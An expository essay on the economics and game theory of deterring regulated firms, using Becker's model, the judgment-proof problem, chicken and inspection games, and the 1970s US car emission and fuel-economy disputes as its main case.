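# Deterrence and compliance when regulated firms have far more at stake than enforcers

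## How penalties deter, and what happens when the firm has more at stake

Deterrence means keeping people or firms from breaking a rule by making them expect to lose more than they gain. A regulator, such as an environmental agency or a competition authority, issues a rule, watches for violations and penalises the violators it finds, for example by fining them, revoking their licences or banning them from a market. For many rules this is simple, because compliance costs little, the fine is large and the regulator would readily impose it. Deterrence is harder when a firm can earn far more from the violation than the law can take away, or when the regulator would hurt itself by punishing the firm. This problem has come up with car emissions, economic sanctions, city transport licences and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence.

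Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the economic theory of deterrence to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's writing in 1789. Economists then wrote almost nothing on the subject until Gary Becker published an essay on it in 1968.

### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 essay) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker set aside the theories of crime current in the 1960s, which ranged from skull types to family upbringing and disenchantment with society. In his view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it applies to firms with little adjustment.

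Three quantities do the work. The gain from violation, G, is what the firm earns or saves by breaking the rule, including the compliance costs it avoids. The loss if punished, L, is everything the penalty takes from the firm: the fine, a lost licence or market, a damaged reputation. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the regulator finds the violation and actually punishes it. Count a firm that complies as earning zero. A firm that violates earns G in any event, and with probability p it also loses L, so on average it can expect

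G − p × L.

The firm does better to comply when that figure is negative, which is to say when

p × L > G.

This is the deterrence condition. It holds for a firm that weighs only expected money, and so is indifferent between losing $1m for certain and a one-in-ten risk of losing $10m. Becker's own formula also allows for other attitudes to risk. A firm that dislikes risk complies somewhat sooner than the condition implies, and a firm that enjoys it holds out longer. Becker also showed that those who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, while those who dislike it respond more to the penalty.

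Suppose a firm would gain $10m from a violation and lose $40m if punished. Dividing the gain (G) by the loss (L) gives the lowest detection probability that deters, here 25%. At 30% the expected loss is $12m and the firm complies, but at 20% it is $8m and the firm violates. If the gain rises to $100m and the penalty stays at $40m, the required probability is 250%, which is impossible. Even if punishment were certain, the firm would end up $60m ahead, so more inspectors or better monitoring would not deter it.

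Errors by the regulator make the condition harder to meet. Letting a guilty firm off lowers p directly. Punishing an innocent firm also weakens deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, because it shrinks the difference in risk between complying and violating. Suppose p is 30% for the firm with $10m to gain and $40m to lose. If the firm would also run a 10% risk of wrongful punishment when it complies, violating adds only 20 percentage points to its risk. That adds $8m to its expected loss, which is less than the $10m gain, so the firm violates.

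### What "more at stake" can mean

Saying that a firm has more at stake than its regulator can mean that G is large, that L is large, or that the regulator cares little about the outcome. People easily confuse these meanings, but the first two have opposite effects. A large G makes violation more tempting, while a large L makes compliance more likely. An enforcer with a small stake is less likely to punish, which lowers p.

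A firm worth $1bn that depends on a single licence can be very easy to deter. If breaking a rule would save it $10m and the regulator would respond by revoking the licence, any detection probability above 1% is enough. But the same penalty can't deter the firm if compliance would also put it out of business. G is then $1bn as well, because violating the rule keeps it in business, and deterrence would require p × $1bn to exceed $1bn, which is impossible because p can't exceed 1. The firm would certainly lose everything by complying but might survive by violating the rule, so it violates the rule.

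Something like the second situation can arise inside companies. Coffee (1981), *No Soul to Damn*, an article on corporate punishment, describes a large chemical company that put toxic mercury into the Niagara River. A consultant to the prosecution told Coffee that the plant manager had apparently feared the cost of new equipment, because the plant was obsolete and the company would have closed it rather than pay for compliance. The manager's job depended on the plant, which was only one of several the company owned.

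That raises the question of whose G and L the condition should contain. In Coffee's example, a company would probably think a crime with a 40% risk of discovery too dangerous, but a middle manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may commit it anyway, since the company's conviction would affect the manager only indirectly. Economists reply that a company with enough to lose will police its own staff. Coffee doubted that it always can, because some misconduct is easily hidden from head office, and noted that a company has little reason to try if the law cannot adequately penalise it.

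The enforcer's stake affects deterrence through p. Officials who impose a penalty do not keep the fine, and they may face legal bills, angry voters, or lost jobs or tax revenue in the region. Call this burden of carrying out the threat K. Suppose the firm with the $1bn licence and $10m to gain believes that the regulator has only a one in 200 chance of going through with revocation. Its expected loss is $5m, which is less than its gain, so it violates despite the size of the threat. Often a threat fails to deter because it is so large, since the penalties that hurt a large firm most also tend to hurt its workers and customers.

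### Why the law cannot simply raise the penalty

If a $40m penalty is too small, the state could raise it to $1bn. A firm with $100m to gain would then comply at any p above 10%, and with a $10bn penalty it would comply at any p above 1%. Becker's model supports a similar approach. Inspectors and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it, so if firms respond only to p × L, the state can deter them just as well, and more cheaply, with rare detection and very large fines.

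Statutes nevertheless set maximum penalties, and there are decent reasons to keep them moderate. A very large fine at a low probability exposes people who dislike risk to a lot of it, which Polinsky and Shavell count as a loss to society. They also point to marginal deterrence, the use of graded penalties to steer violators towards less harmful violations. If the maximum fine is the same for a small release of pollutant into a river as for a large one, it gives a factory no reason to stop at the small one. The drawback of a moderate maximum is that it stays fixed when G grows.

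Even without a legal maximum, a fine is limited by what the firm can pay. A court can jail a person who cannot pay, but not a company, so the company's wealth limits the punishment it can face. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, is said to have complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", and Coffee took the article's title from the remark. Coffee gives the example of a corporation worth $10m that could gain $1m by a crime. If the risk of being caught is 8%, the fine needed to cancel the gain is $12.5m, more than the corporation has. At that detection rate, no fine can deter it from a crime that brings in more than $800,000.

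Coffee named this the deterrence trap, and the name fits equally well when the ceiling on fines is a legal maximum. How often firms fall into it depends on p, which Coffee thought was low for many corporate offences. A safety or environmental violation can stay inside one firm, and its victims may never learn of the harm, whereas price-fixing needs several companies and many employees, any of whom may talk. If the gain is $10m and the detection rate is under 10%, the fine needed to deter exceeds $100m, and Coffee wrote in 1981 that few corporations could pay that. The arithmetic is sound, but Coffee admitted that nobody had even a rough estimate of how much white-collar crime takes place, so how widely the argument applies is a matter of judgment. The wealth limit also matters less for the very largest firms. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay $100m, so the legal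 maximum limits its fine instead.

The economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed the same ceiling for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay everything a court finds it owes. Shavell began by observing that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so when the possible harm exceeds its assets, it ignores the excess.

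Shavell illustrates the effect on safety with an electric utility that has $200m in assets and a nuclear plant that could do $1bn of damage. Suppose a safety measure costs $5m and would cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. It would prevent $10m of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the utility can lose only $200m, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by just $2m, and it won't spend the $5m. It may also build a plant that it would not have built if it had to pay the full cost of an accident.

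That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the utility pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If proper care means installing the measure, doing so removes the utility's whole 3% risk of losing $200m. That is worth $6m to the utility, so it spends the $5m. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care from firms with too few assets for strict liability to do so. The negligence rule also fails when the firm's assets are small enough.

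Shavell found a drawback in each remedy. Compulsory liability insurance makes the firm pay for the whole expected harm through its premium, but if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, a fully insured firm has less reason to take care than an uninsured one with its own assets at risk. A minimum-assets rule excludes some firms that could have paid for the harm they were expected to cause. Lawmakers can extend liability to parent companies or shareholders, which helps to the extent that those parties have money and control the firm. They can also require specific safety measures, if they know which ones to require. The threat of prison deters managers whom fines do not reach, but at public expense. Whom to penalize remains unsettled. Pommey (2026) showed that when the people inside a firm may be unable to pay, the way a regulator divides the penalty among them affects how much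 care they take, whereas standard theory treats the division as irrelevant.

Raising L may also lower p. Coffee observed that a severe corporate fine falls on shareholders, employees and others who did nothing wrong, and expected judges to hold back for that reason. Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, tested a related idea in the laboratory. They paired each potential thief with a judge. The thief could take money meant for charity, but the money might also vanish by chance if the thief left it alone. The judge saw only that it was gone and decided whether to impose a fine. When chance could make an innocent person look guilty, judges punished less often if the fine was higher; otherwise, the size of the fine made no significant difference to their decisions. As a result of this reluctance, a higher fine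 discouraged theft less than it would have if judges had ignored its size.

The judges in that experiment paid nothing to punish and had no relation to the accused. A regulator deciding whether to punish a major employer has more reasons to hesitate, though it may also have better evidence.

### Games, equilibria and threats

In Becker's model, the state sets p through its spending on police and courts. The firm takes p as given, much as a walker takes the chance of rain, and nobody responds to what the firm then does. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected to this in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). Police respond to speeding, whereas leaving umbrellas at home does not make rain more likely. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

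The alternative is to model the firm and the regulator together, as a game. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a game as a formal description of a situation in which several players' choices affect one another. The description specifies who the players are, what each can do and know, and how much each values every outcome. Becker modeled the firm as facing a decision problem, which is a game with only one player.

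An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. It is stable in that sense, but it can still be bad for everyone. Some games have several equilibria, and others have none in which each player sticks to one action. Tsebelis used drivers and police as an example of the second kind. If the police patrol, drivers slow down. Patrols then waste money, so the police stop, drivers speed again, and the police resume patrolling. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random. Drivers speed just often enough that the police do equally well by patrolling or not, and the police patrol just often enough that drivers do equally well by speeding or not.

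A regulator usually threatens first and punishes later, so its threat is credible only if it would still want to punish the firm after being defied. Reinhard Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics partly for a way of ruling out equilibria that rest on non-credible threats. Mäler explained in the *Award ceremony speech* that such threats are empty because carrying them out would go against the interest of whoever made them. A city that threatens to close its only bus company is making an empty threat if it has no other buses to run. The company can see that, so Becker's p is close to zero whatever the statute provides.

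Three kinds of game make p depend on the players' choices instead of fixing it. In the chicken game, each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does, so p depends on whether the regulator would rather bear K or R, the credibility it loses by threatening and then backing down. In the inspection game, the regulator pays for each inspection, so p depends on how often it expects firms to cheat. A heavier penalty may then lead the regulator to inspect less and leave the level of violations unchanged, which Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found happens in some cases but not others. In a contest, such as a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign, each side's chance of winning rises with what it spends, and a firm with $100m at stake has good reason to outspend an agency whose officials gain little by winning.

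## US carmakers and the emission and fuel-economy standards

In December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set car emission limits that no existing technology could meet. New cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Manufacturers needed a certificate for each model before selling it, so a company that missed the limits would have no new cars to sell. Economists call such a rule technology-forcing because firms must develop new technology to comply.

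Few regulators have had a heavier penalty to impose. A company that could not sell its new models would have lost nearly all its American car business, so the deterrence condition should have held even at a very low p. But about one American job in seven depended on cars, so closing the factories would also have hurt the country. K was enormous too, and the carmakers pointed this out from the start. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an advocacy group's collection of industry warnings, quotes the Ford executive Lee Iacocca calling the bill "a threat to the entire American economy".

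The gentler laws that Congress tried first, in 1965 and 1967, tied emission limits to what existing technology could achieve. The technology then developed only haltingly, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the dispute that followed. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the technology's development. They settled under a decree that forbade them to share research on emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the decree also created a gap in information, which the newly created Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to fill through its own hearings.

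### The escape hatch and the shutdown power

Nobody was sure the carmakers could succeed, so the Act included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year, but only if he found that the public interest required it, that the company had made all good faith efforts, that it had shown the technology was unavailable, and that a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise.

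Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all that May. Of the some 500 test cars he had results from, only one had met both limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which the law required a car to stay clean. Ruckelshaus's staff adjusted the companies' data for factors such as fuel quality and wear, and predicted that the carmakers could comply in time. They based the prediction on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. For the GM car, they combined a GM engine's untreated emissions with results from catalytic converters that had run mostly on Fords.

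The four American applicants took the EPA to court. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back, holding that the agency had to show its prediction was reliable when the only real test results were evidence against it. If the prediction proved wrong, the EPA could in theory shut down Ford, GM and Chrysler, but the judges wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", given the number of jobs at stake. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's principal sponsor, had told the Senate in 1970 that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown were near. The court had now told the carmakers, in a published opinion, that p for the Act's main penalty was close to zero.

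EPA official George Allen had argued that the agency should be strict because it could reverse only one of the two mistakes it might make. It could later relax a standard that nobody could meet, but if it suspended one that firms could have met, it probably could not restore the standard for that year.

The court replied that relaxing the standard late would hurt whichever company had prepared best. The judges thought Ford was ahead of GM, and they noted that the Academy expected the 1975 emission systems to worsen fuel economy, acceleration and handling. If one of the three big companies failed in 1974, the government would probably lower the standard to what that company could manage. Ford would already have tooled up for the stricter limit, so it would be selling more expensive cars that drove worse. The judges saw no remedy for this. They concluded that wrongly refusing a suspension was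 riskier than wrongly granting one, particularly since the Academy expected a one-year delay to have only a small effect on total emissions.

That reasoning gives every company a motive to wait. A firm that expects the government to relent does better to spend little on compliance beforehand, and it has reason to expect this if it believes its rivals will miss the standard. The court tried to limit this effect by insisting that it supported no suspension beyond the first, and it argued that a small exception makes a strict rule easier to keep. It gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to decide again and suggested interim standards, but did not order a suspension itself.

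### From the 1973 suspension to the 1977 deadline

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and granted the one-year delay on 11 April 1973. Time called it a compromise between environmentalists, who feared that Detroit would stall endlessly, and carmakers, who said the limits were unfeasible. His reasoning, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), shows that the firms had made quick progress. The EPA now estimated, at a 95% confidence level, that GM could certify cars making up at least 93% of its sales under the original limits, compared with 55% for Ford, 26% each for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. Two months earlier, the judges had placed GM behind Ford.

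About two-thirds of the industry's sales could therefore have met the limits, which Ruckelshaus judged too little to satisfy basic demand. His main worry was that the industry would have to fit some ten million catalytic converters in its first year of making them, without its usual trial stages, and that a failure could stop assembly lines. He would have discounted this argument if only the carmakers had made it, but two suppliers of catalyst parts made it too, one of them in the strongest terms, although delay would reduce their sales. Their support for the argument is decent evidence that the suspension was more than a surrender to threats.

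The interim standards differed by place, as this table of the limits shows.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal standard | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Limits under the 1970 Act (for 1975; nitrogen oxides for 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975 interim standard, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim standard, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
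| 1977 Act, for 1980 models | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1977 Act, for 1981 models onwards | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Manufacturers could meet the national standard on most models without a catalytic converter, but California's standard required one on nearly every car. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Ruckelshaus expected that if a model failed there, the same company's other models or a competitor's would replace it, so enforcing the standard would have done the public little harm. The government could therefore credibly threaten to keep a car off the market in California.

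Ruckelshaus gave Chrysler an extra year to meet the emission standards even though it was the least prepared company. Chrysler spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as GM and Ford. It had tested converters from Engelhard, an experienced supplier, with promising results, but gave the work to a company whose converter it had never tried on a car. Ruckelshaus found that price was a dominant influence on the choice, which saved about $5 a car. He could not grant the extra year without finding that Chrysler had acted in good faith, and he had "serious reservations" about that. He made the finding anyway, giving decisive weight to the risk that refusal might force Chrysler to close in 1975, with extreme hardship for its workers and suppliers.

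The carmakers did not meet the postponed deadline either. The EPA and Congress put off the final standards three times, to the 1978 model year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). In 1976 a bill containing another extension died in a Senate filibuster that the industry itself supported. The full limits therefore still applied to cars due to go into production in the late summer of 1977, and no company was ready to build cars that met them.

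According to wire reports in The Michigan Daily's *U.S. eases auto fume curbs* (1977), GM warned in late July that it would begin closing plants "immediately" unless Congress passed new standards by the day it was to start making its 1978 models. The carmakers and the United Auto Workers union lobbied together for a bill that would have kept the current limits for two more years and permanently relaxed the carbon monoxide limit to 9.0 grams. Muskie's rival bill would have kept the current limits for one more year and then returned the carbon monoxide limit to 3.4 grams. House and Senate negotiators agreed to keep the current limits for two more years, then return to the original limits for hydrocarbons in 1980 and carbon monoxide in 1981. They kept the 0.4-gram limit for nitrogen oxides only as a research objective. President Carter signed the bill on 7 August.

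The industry had therefore won five or six years of delay and a looser limit on one pollutant, but not the permanent relaxation on carbon monoxide. Its cars had become much cleaner in the meantime, since even the 1975 interim standard required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions more than 80% below those of cars without controls.

### The dispute as a chicken game

The chicken game is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here the firm can comply or hold out, and the regulator can hold firm or yield. Let B be the regulator's gain from full compliance. Let the firm's payoff be zero if it escapes the rule altogether and −G if it complies.

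| | Regulator holds firm | Regulator yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds out** | Firm −L, regulator −K | Firm 0, regulator −R |
| **Firm complies** | Firm −G, regulator B | Firm −G/2, regulator B/2 |

If only the firm gives way, it loses G and the regulator gets the full benefit. If both give way, they reach a compromise, such as an interim standard, which costs the firm half as much and gives the regulator half the benefit. If neither gives way, the firm loses L, its American sales, and the regulator suffers K, mass unemployment and the political consequences. If only the regulator gives way, it loses R, mainly its credibility. The game is chicken when L is greater than G and K is greater than R, so that each side would rather give way alone than have both hold out.

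There are two equilibria. Either the firm complies because it is sure the regulator won't back down, or the regulator backs down because it is sure the firm won't comply. In each case, the side that held out is glad it did. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium occurs, which is why both sides work so hard to appear unwilling to yield.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the regulator holds firm with probability q. A firm that holds out can expect −qL. A firm that complies can expect −qG − (1 − q)G/2, which simplifies to −(1 + q)G/2. The firm is indifferent when the two are equal:

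qL = (1 + q)G/2, so q = G/(2L − G).

Now suppose the firm holds out with probability h. The regulator can expect −hK + (1 − h)B from holding firm and −hR + (1 − h)B/2 from yielding. Setting these equal gives

h(K − R) = (1 − h)B/2, so h = (B/2)/(B/2 + K − R).

With B = 4, K = 10 and R = 2, the firm holds out 2/(2 + 8) of the time, or 20%. If a shutdown becomes more painful for the regulator and K rises to 18, the figure falls to 2/(2 + 16), or 11%. Read as a prediction, this means that carmakers comply more often when carrying out the threat would hurt the government more. An equally strange result is that a heavier penalty on the firm (a higher L) makes the regulator less likely to impose it and has no effect on how often the firm holds out.

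The oddity arises because each side's odds must leave the other side indifferent, so the firm's odds depend on the regulator's payoffs and the regulator's on the firm's. If K has just risen to 18 and the firm still holds out 20% of the time, the regulator gets −0.4 on average by holding out and 1.2 by yielding, so it yields. A firm that notices this will hold out every time. Play then moves away from the mixed equilibrium and towards the outcome in which the firm wins, as common sense suggests it would when carrying out the threat becomes more damaging to the regulator. The formula doesn't explain how the two sides would arrive at its odds, and a small change in what either side expects is enough to move them away from those odds.

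The table leaves out some of what worried the court. It treats the industry as a single firm, so it omits the case in which a leader pays G in full and the government then relaxes the rule for its rivals. It also assumes that the firm is able to comply, which was in real doubt in 1972. Ruckelshaus thought that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the companies had started work on other engines in early 1971, though he conceded that this was hindsight. Honda's new engine was passing the tests with ease. Inability was a weaker excuse by 1977, when a speech in the Congressional Record asserted that every US carmaker had stated it could meet the Senate bill's limits for 1980.

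### Moving first, commitment and doubt about resolve

The mixed equilibrium assumes that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, but the government chooses after carmakers do. A company must settle its designs and order machinery about two years before production starts, so by the time the government decides whether to enforce, the company has either prepared or failed to.

This order favours the firm. If the firm has not prepared, the regulator loses R by relenting or K by carrying on, so with K = 10 and R = 2 it relents. The firm can work this out in advance, so it holds out and loses nothing. An extra year of preparation by every company might have been cheap, but once that year had passed, the regulator could enforce the rule only by closing factories.

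A regulator can move before the firms only by committing itself to a choice that is hard to undo. The 1970 Act attempted this by writing emission limits and deadlines into the statute and allowing the EPA to grant only one year's delay. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that such details of implementation strongly affect whether new technology appears. They compare the emission limits with a federal airbag requirement from about the same time. In earlier work, they argued that the EPA's threat was more credible because further delay needed an Act of Congress, whereas the road-safety agency could postpone its own rule. Carmakers did fit catalytic converters, while the airbag programme kept changing course and missed its goals.

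Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this comparison does not examine the technology itself. Both devices required carmakers and their suppliers to work closely together, and one may have been harder to perfect. With only two cases, the two explanations are difficult to separate. The events of 1977 also show the limits of a commitment written into a statute. The EPA could not yield, so the pressure moved to Congress, which yielded with days to spare.

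Doubt about the regulator's resolve can do some of the work of commitment. Suppose the firm moves first and believes there is a chance π (the Greek letter pi) that the regulator will carry out its threat. Holding out then costs it πL on average and complying costs it G, so it complies when

π > G/L.

This is the deterrence condition again, with π in place of p. If G = 1 and L = 50, a 2% chance is enough to deter. The threat can therefore work even if regulators would not usually close a factory, as long as one in 30 would do so because it is stubborn, badly informed, or unable to stop a process it has started. The 1976 filibuster nearly created the last situation, because the ban on selling 1978 models would have taken effect if Congress had failed to agree.

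The real ratio of G to L was probably small as well. The EPA expected the emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, a few per cent of the price of a car, while a company without certificates would have had almost nothing to sell. Yet in 1977 no company was ready. One explanation is that they thought a shutdown very unlikely, as the court had. Another is that preparing would have cost far more than a converter, because of the development work and the risk of stopped production lines. A third is that each company could see that the others were unprepared, which made it safer to be unprepared too. If only one company fails, its rivals can supply its customers, but if they all fail, nobody can, and K is at its highest. The decision on Chrysler suggests that a large company had some of this protection even if it failed alone.

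California's interim standard covered only one state's sales, so G and L were both about a tenth as large. Their ratio, and therefore the chance of enforcement that the government needed, stayed about the same. But the actual chance of enforcement was much higher, because a model's absence from one state would not have caused a national crisis. A smaller penalty can therefore deter better than a larger one if the regulator is prepared to impose it.

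Some standoffs last for months, and both sides lose money until one yields and the other takes the prize. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Suppose a stoppage costs the firm and the regulator 1 each per month, and winning is worth 20 to the firm but only 5 to the regulator. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's monthly cost of waiting must equal its prize multiplied by the monthly chance that its rival quits. The regulator therefore quits at a rate of 1/20, or 5% a month, and the firm at a rate of 1/5, or 20%. The regulator outlasts the firm four times out of five, although it has a quarter as much to gain. As before, the result is perverse because each side's chance of quitting depends on its rival's prize rather than its own.

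This result reverses if each side thinks there is just a 1% chance that the other will never quit. Each month that one side stays in, its rival has more reason to think it is stubborn. This suspicion grows faster about the side that would otherwise quit sooner, which here is the firm. A regulator that is willing to quit can see that the firm will convince it long before it can convince the firm, so it has little reason to start fighting. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain of the other's stubbornness at the same time, which is possible only if the regulator usually gives up at the outset. The chance that it stays in at all is 0.01 raised to the power 1 − 5/20, or about 3%. The regulator therefore concedes immediately about 97% of the time, and the side with more at stake nearly always wins.

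The summer of 1977 fits this second version better than the first, since Congress settled before any plant closed. But it is only one episode, and Congress did not give the industry everything it wanted. The carmakers also suffered no attrition before that August, because each year of delay from 1973 on saved them money. The dispute became expensive for them only as the date for starting production approached.

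### Fuel economy and Kleit's model of relief

Congress added fuel-economy standards in 1975, starting with the 1978 model year, and this time it gave the executive branch some power to lower them. Carmakers asked for relief in 1984 and again in 1985. The government granted it only as the model years in question were beginning, too late for carmakers to redesign their cars. If the government had refused at that point, a company could have complied only by selling fewer of its large cars.

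Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, used this episode and the emission dispute to motivate a model of time-inconsistent rules, which the government wants to announce but will not want to enforce later. By backward reasoning, such rules should never work, because firms would foresee the government relenting and invest nothing. Kleit, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that this is plainly untrue of the 1970s, when the carmakers complained and won some delay but eventually installed the controls, and he set out to explain why.

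His answer is that "the government" is more than one actor. Congress gives a bureau the job of enforcing the standard. The committee that wrote the standard oversees the bureau and influences its budget, so the bureau always prefers to enforce. The president cares about the welfare of the whole country and would grant relief if enforcement had become wasteful, but may be too busy or too weak to overrule the bureau. The firm does not know which kind of president it faces, so it assigns a probability P to relief (capitalized to distinguish it from p, the probability of punishment).

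The firm can improve its cars early, through research and redesign, or late, by changing what it sells. An early improvement of size F costs aF² and a late one of size H costs bH², where b is normally larger than a. Suppose a = 1, b = 3, and each unit of improvement is worth 6 to society. The best plan is then 3 units early and 1 late, which gives a standard of 4. The firm pays 9 for the early part and 3 for the late part, a total of 12, and the improvements are worth 24 to society.

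If the firm does nothing early and the bureau insists on the full standard, the firm must make all 4 units late, at a cost of 48. That is twice what the units are worth, so a president who can intervene will. The sensible choice at that stage is to lower the standard to 1 unit, which costs 3 and is worth 6. The firm then pays 3 instead of 12. If it had invested early, the president would still have asked for 1 more unit, so the early work would have saved it nothing. A firm that is certain of relief therefore makes no early investment.

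When relief is uncertain, early work pays off only if relief does not come, which has probability 1 − P. The firm invests until the cost of a little more early improvement equals the late cost it can expect to save. With S for the full standard, this means

aF = (1 − P)b(S − F).

Solving for F and dividing by the best early investment gives the fraction of it that the firm actually makes:

k = (1 − P)(a + b)/(a + (1 − P)b).

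With a = 1 and b = 3, k is 0.8 when the probability of relief, P, is 0.5, and 0.31 when P is 0.9. Catching up late is so expensive that a firm facing even odds of relief still does most of the work, and investment collapses only when relief is very likely.

The formula describes a firm's last dealing with the government. Kleit's full model has two rounds. If a president grants relief in the first, he reveals that he can overrule the bureau, and the firm will then invest nothing in the second. To avoid this, even a strong president refuses relief for a small shortfall. A firm therefore gains nothing by missing the standard slightly, so it either complies in full or misses by enough that a strong president will grant relief.

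Kleit calculated how likely a strong president can be before firms choose the second course. With a = 1 and b = 3, and a government that values the future about as much as the firm does, the limit is 44%. If the government values the next round less than a fifth as much as the present one, as it might shortly before an election, the limit drops to 16%. In nearly every case Kleit tried, the bureau had to be more likely than the president to have the last word. He thought government may need to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe it. Similar reasoning supports putting an independent agency in charge of economic sanctions.

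A bureau that nobody can overrule will enforce the standard even if the technology fails through no fault of the firm, which is the mistake the D.C. Circuit feared most in 1973. The model leaves out this drawback because it assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. It also assumes that the firm must meet whatever standard finally applies. That was roughly true of emissions, but a carmaker that missed the fuel-economy standard could pay a penalty based on the number of cars it sold, as Puller (2006) notes in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. Kleit offered no data on whether companies that fell short did so by a wide margin.

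Kleit's model assumes that the firm's costs are known and the government's response is uncertain. In Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988), as Puller summarises it, the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry can invent. The industry then invests too little, because success would reveal that it could meet a stricter rule. Yao's model may describe the early 1970s better, when the EPA had to subpoena test results and guess how a GM car would perform with a converter. A stubborn bureau helps when firms doubt the government's resolve, but a regulator unsure of the firms' ability needs independent evidence about the technology, such as the Academy's studies or suppliers' testimony.

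Both models treat the industry as one decision-maker, and Puller showed that competition can change the result. A company that can comply more cheaply than its rivals may innovate to prompt a stricter standard, because that standard will raise their costs more than its own. In the 1980s GM and Ford generally opposed a fuel-economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, but Chrysler, which had by then dropped many of its large cars, favoured a higher one. With enough such rivalry, a regulator that can still change the standard may obtain more clean technology than one that has committed to a standard in advance.

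The judges of 1973 had feared that Ford's lead would instead become a handicap. Whether a lead helps or hurts a firm depends on whose progress the regulator follows. Firms have a reason to race if the regulator tightens the rule when the leader succeeds, but they have a reason to wait if it loosens the rule whenever a large laggard fails.

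## Laboratory experiments on inspectors and violators

Many firms can hide whether they have complied, unlike American carmakers, which could not sell a model without a certificate. A factory may switch off its filters at night, for example, and the regulator will find out only if it pays for an inspection. Game theorists study this situation with the inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to violate a rule and a regulator decides whether to inspect. The game's best-known prediction is that heavier fines do not reduce violations, and several research teams have tested it in the laboratory with real money.

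### How the game works

Suppose the firm and the regulator each choose without seeing the other's choice. The firm gains G by violating and loses L if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the regulator k and always exposes a violation, so the detection probability p is the probability of an inspection. Catching a violation is worth b to the regulator, whether in public credit, promotions or harm stopped. The inspection cost k is separate from K, the harm a regulator suffers by carrying out a threat, which this game leaves out.

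| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | Firm G − L, regulator b − k | Firm G, regulator 0 |
| **Firm complies** | Firm 0, regulator −k | Firm 0, regulator 0 |

If L is greater than G and b is greater than k, the two sides chase each other in a circle, like the drivers and police in Tsebelis's example, and the only equilibrium is mixed. When the regulator inspects with probability p, violating earns the firm G − pL on average and complying earns it nothing. The firm is indifferent when

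p = G/L.

When the firm violates with probability v, inspecting earns the regulator vb − k and staying at home earns it nothing. The regulator is indifferent when

v = k/b.

The firm's gain and the fine therefore set the inspection rate, and the regulator's own costs and rewards set the violation rate. This table shows some cases in which an inspection costs 1.

| Gain (G) | Loss if punished (L) | Value of a catch (b) | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
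|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 30 | 25 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 25 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

Doubling the firm's gain from a violation, G, from 10 to 20 doubles the inspection rate needed to deter violations but does not make them more frequent. When G is 30, it exceeds the fine of 25, so no inspection rate deters the firm. The regulator then inspects every time because every inspection catches a violation, and the firm still gains 5 after paying the fine.

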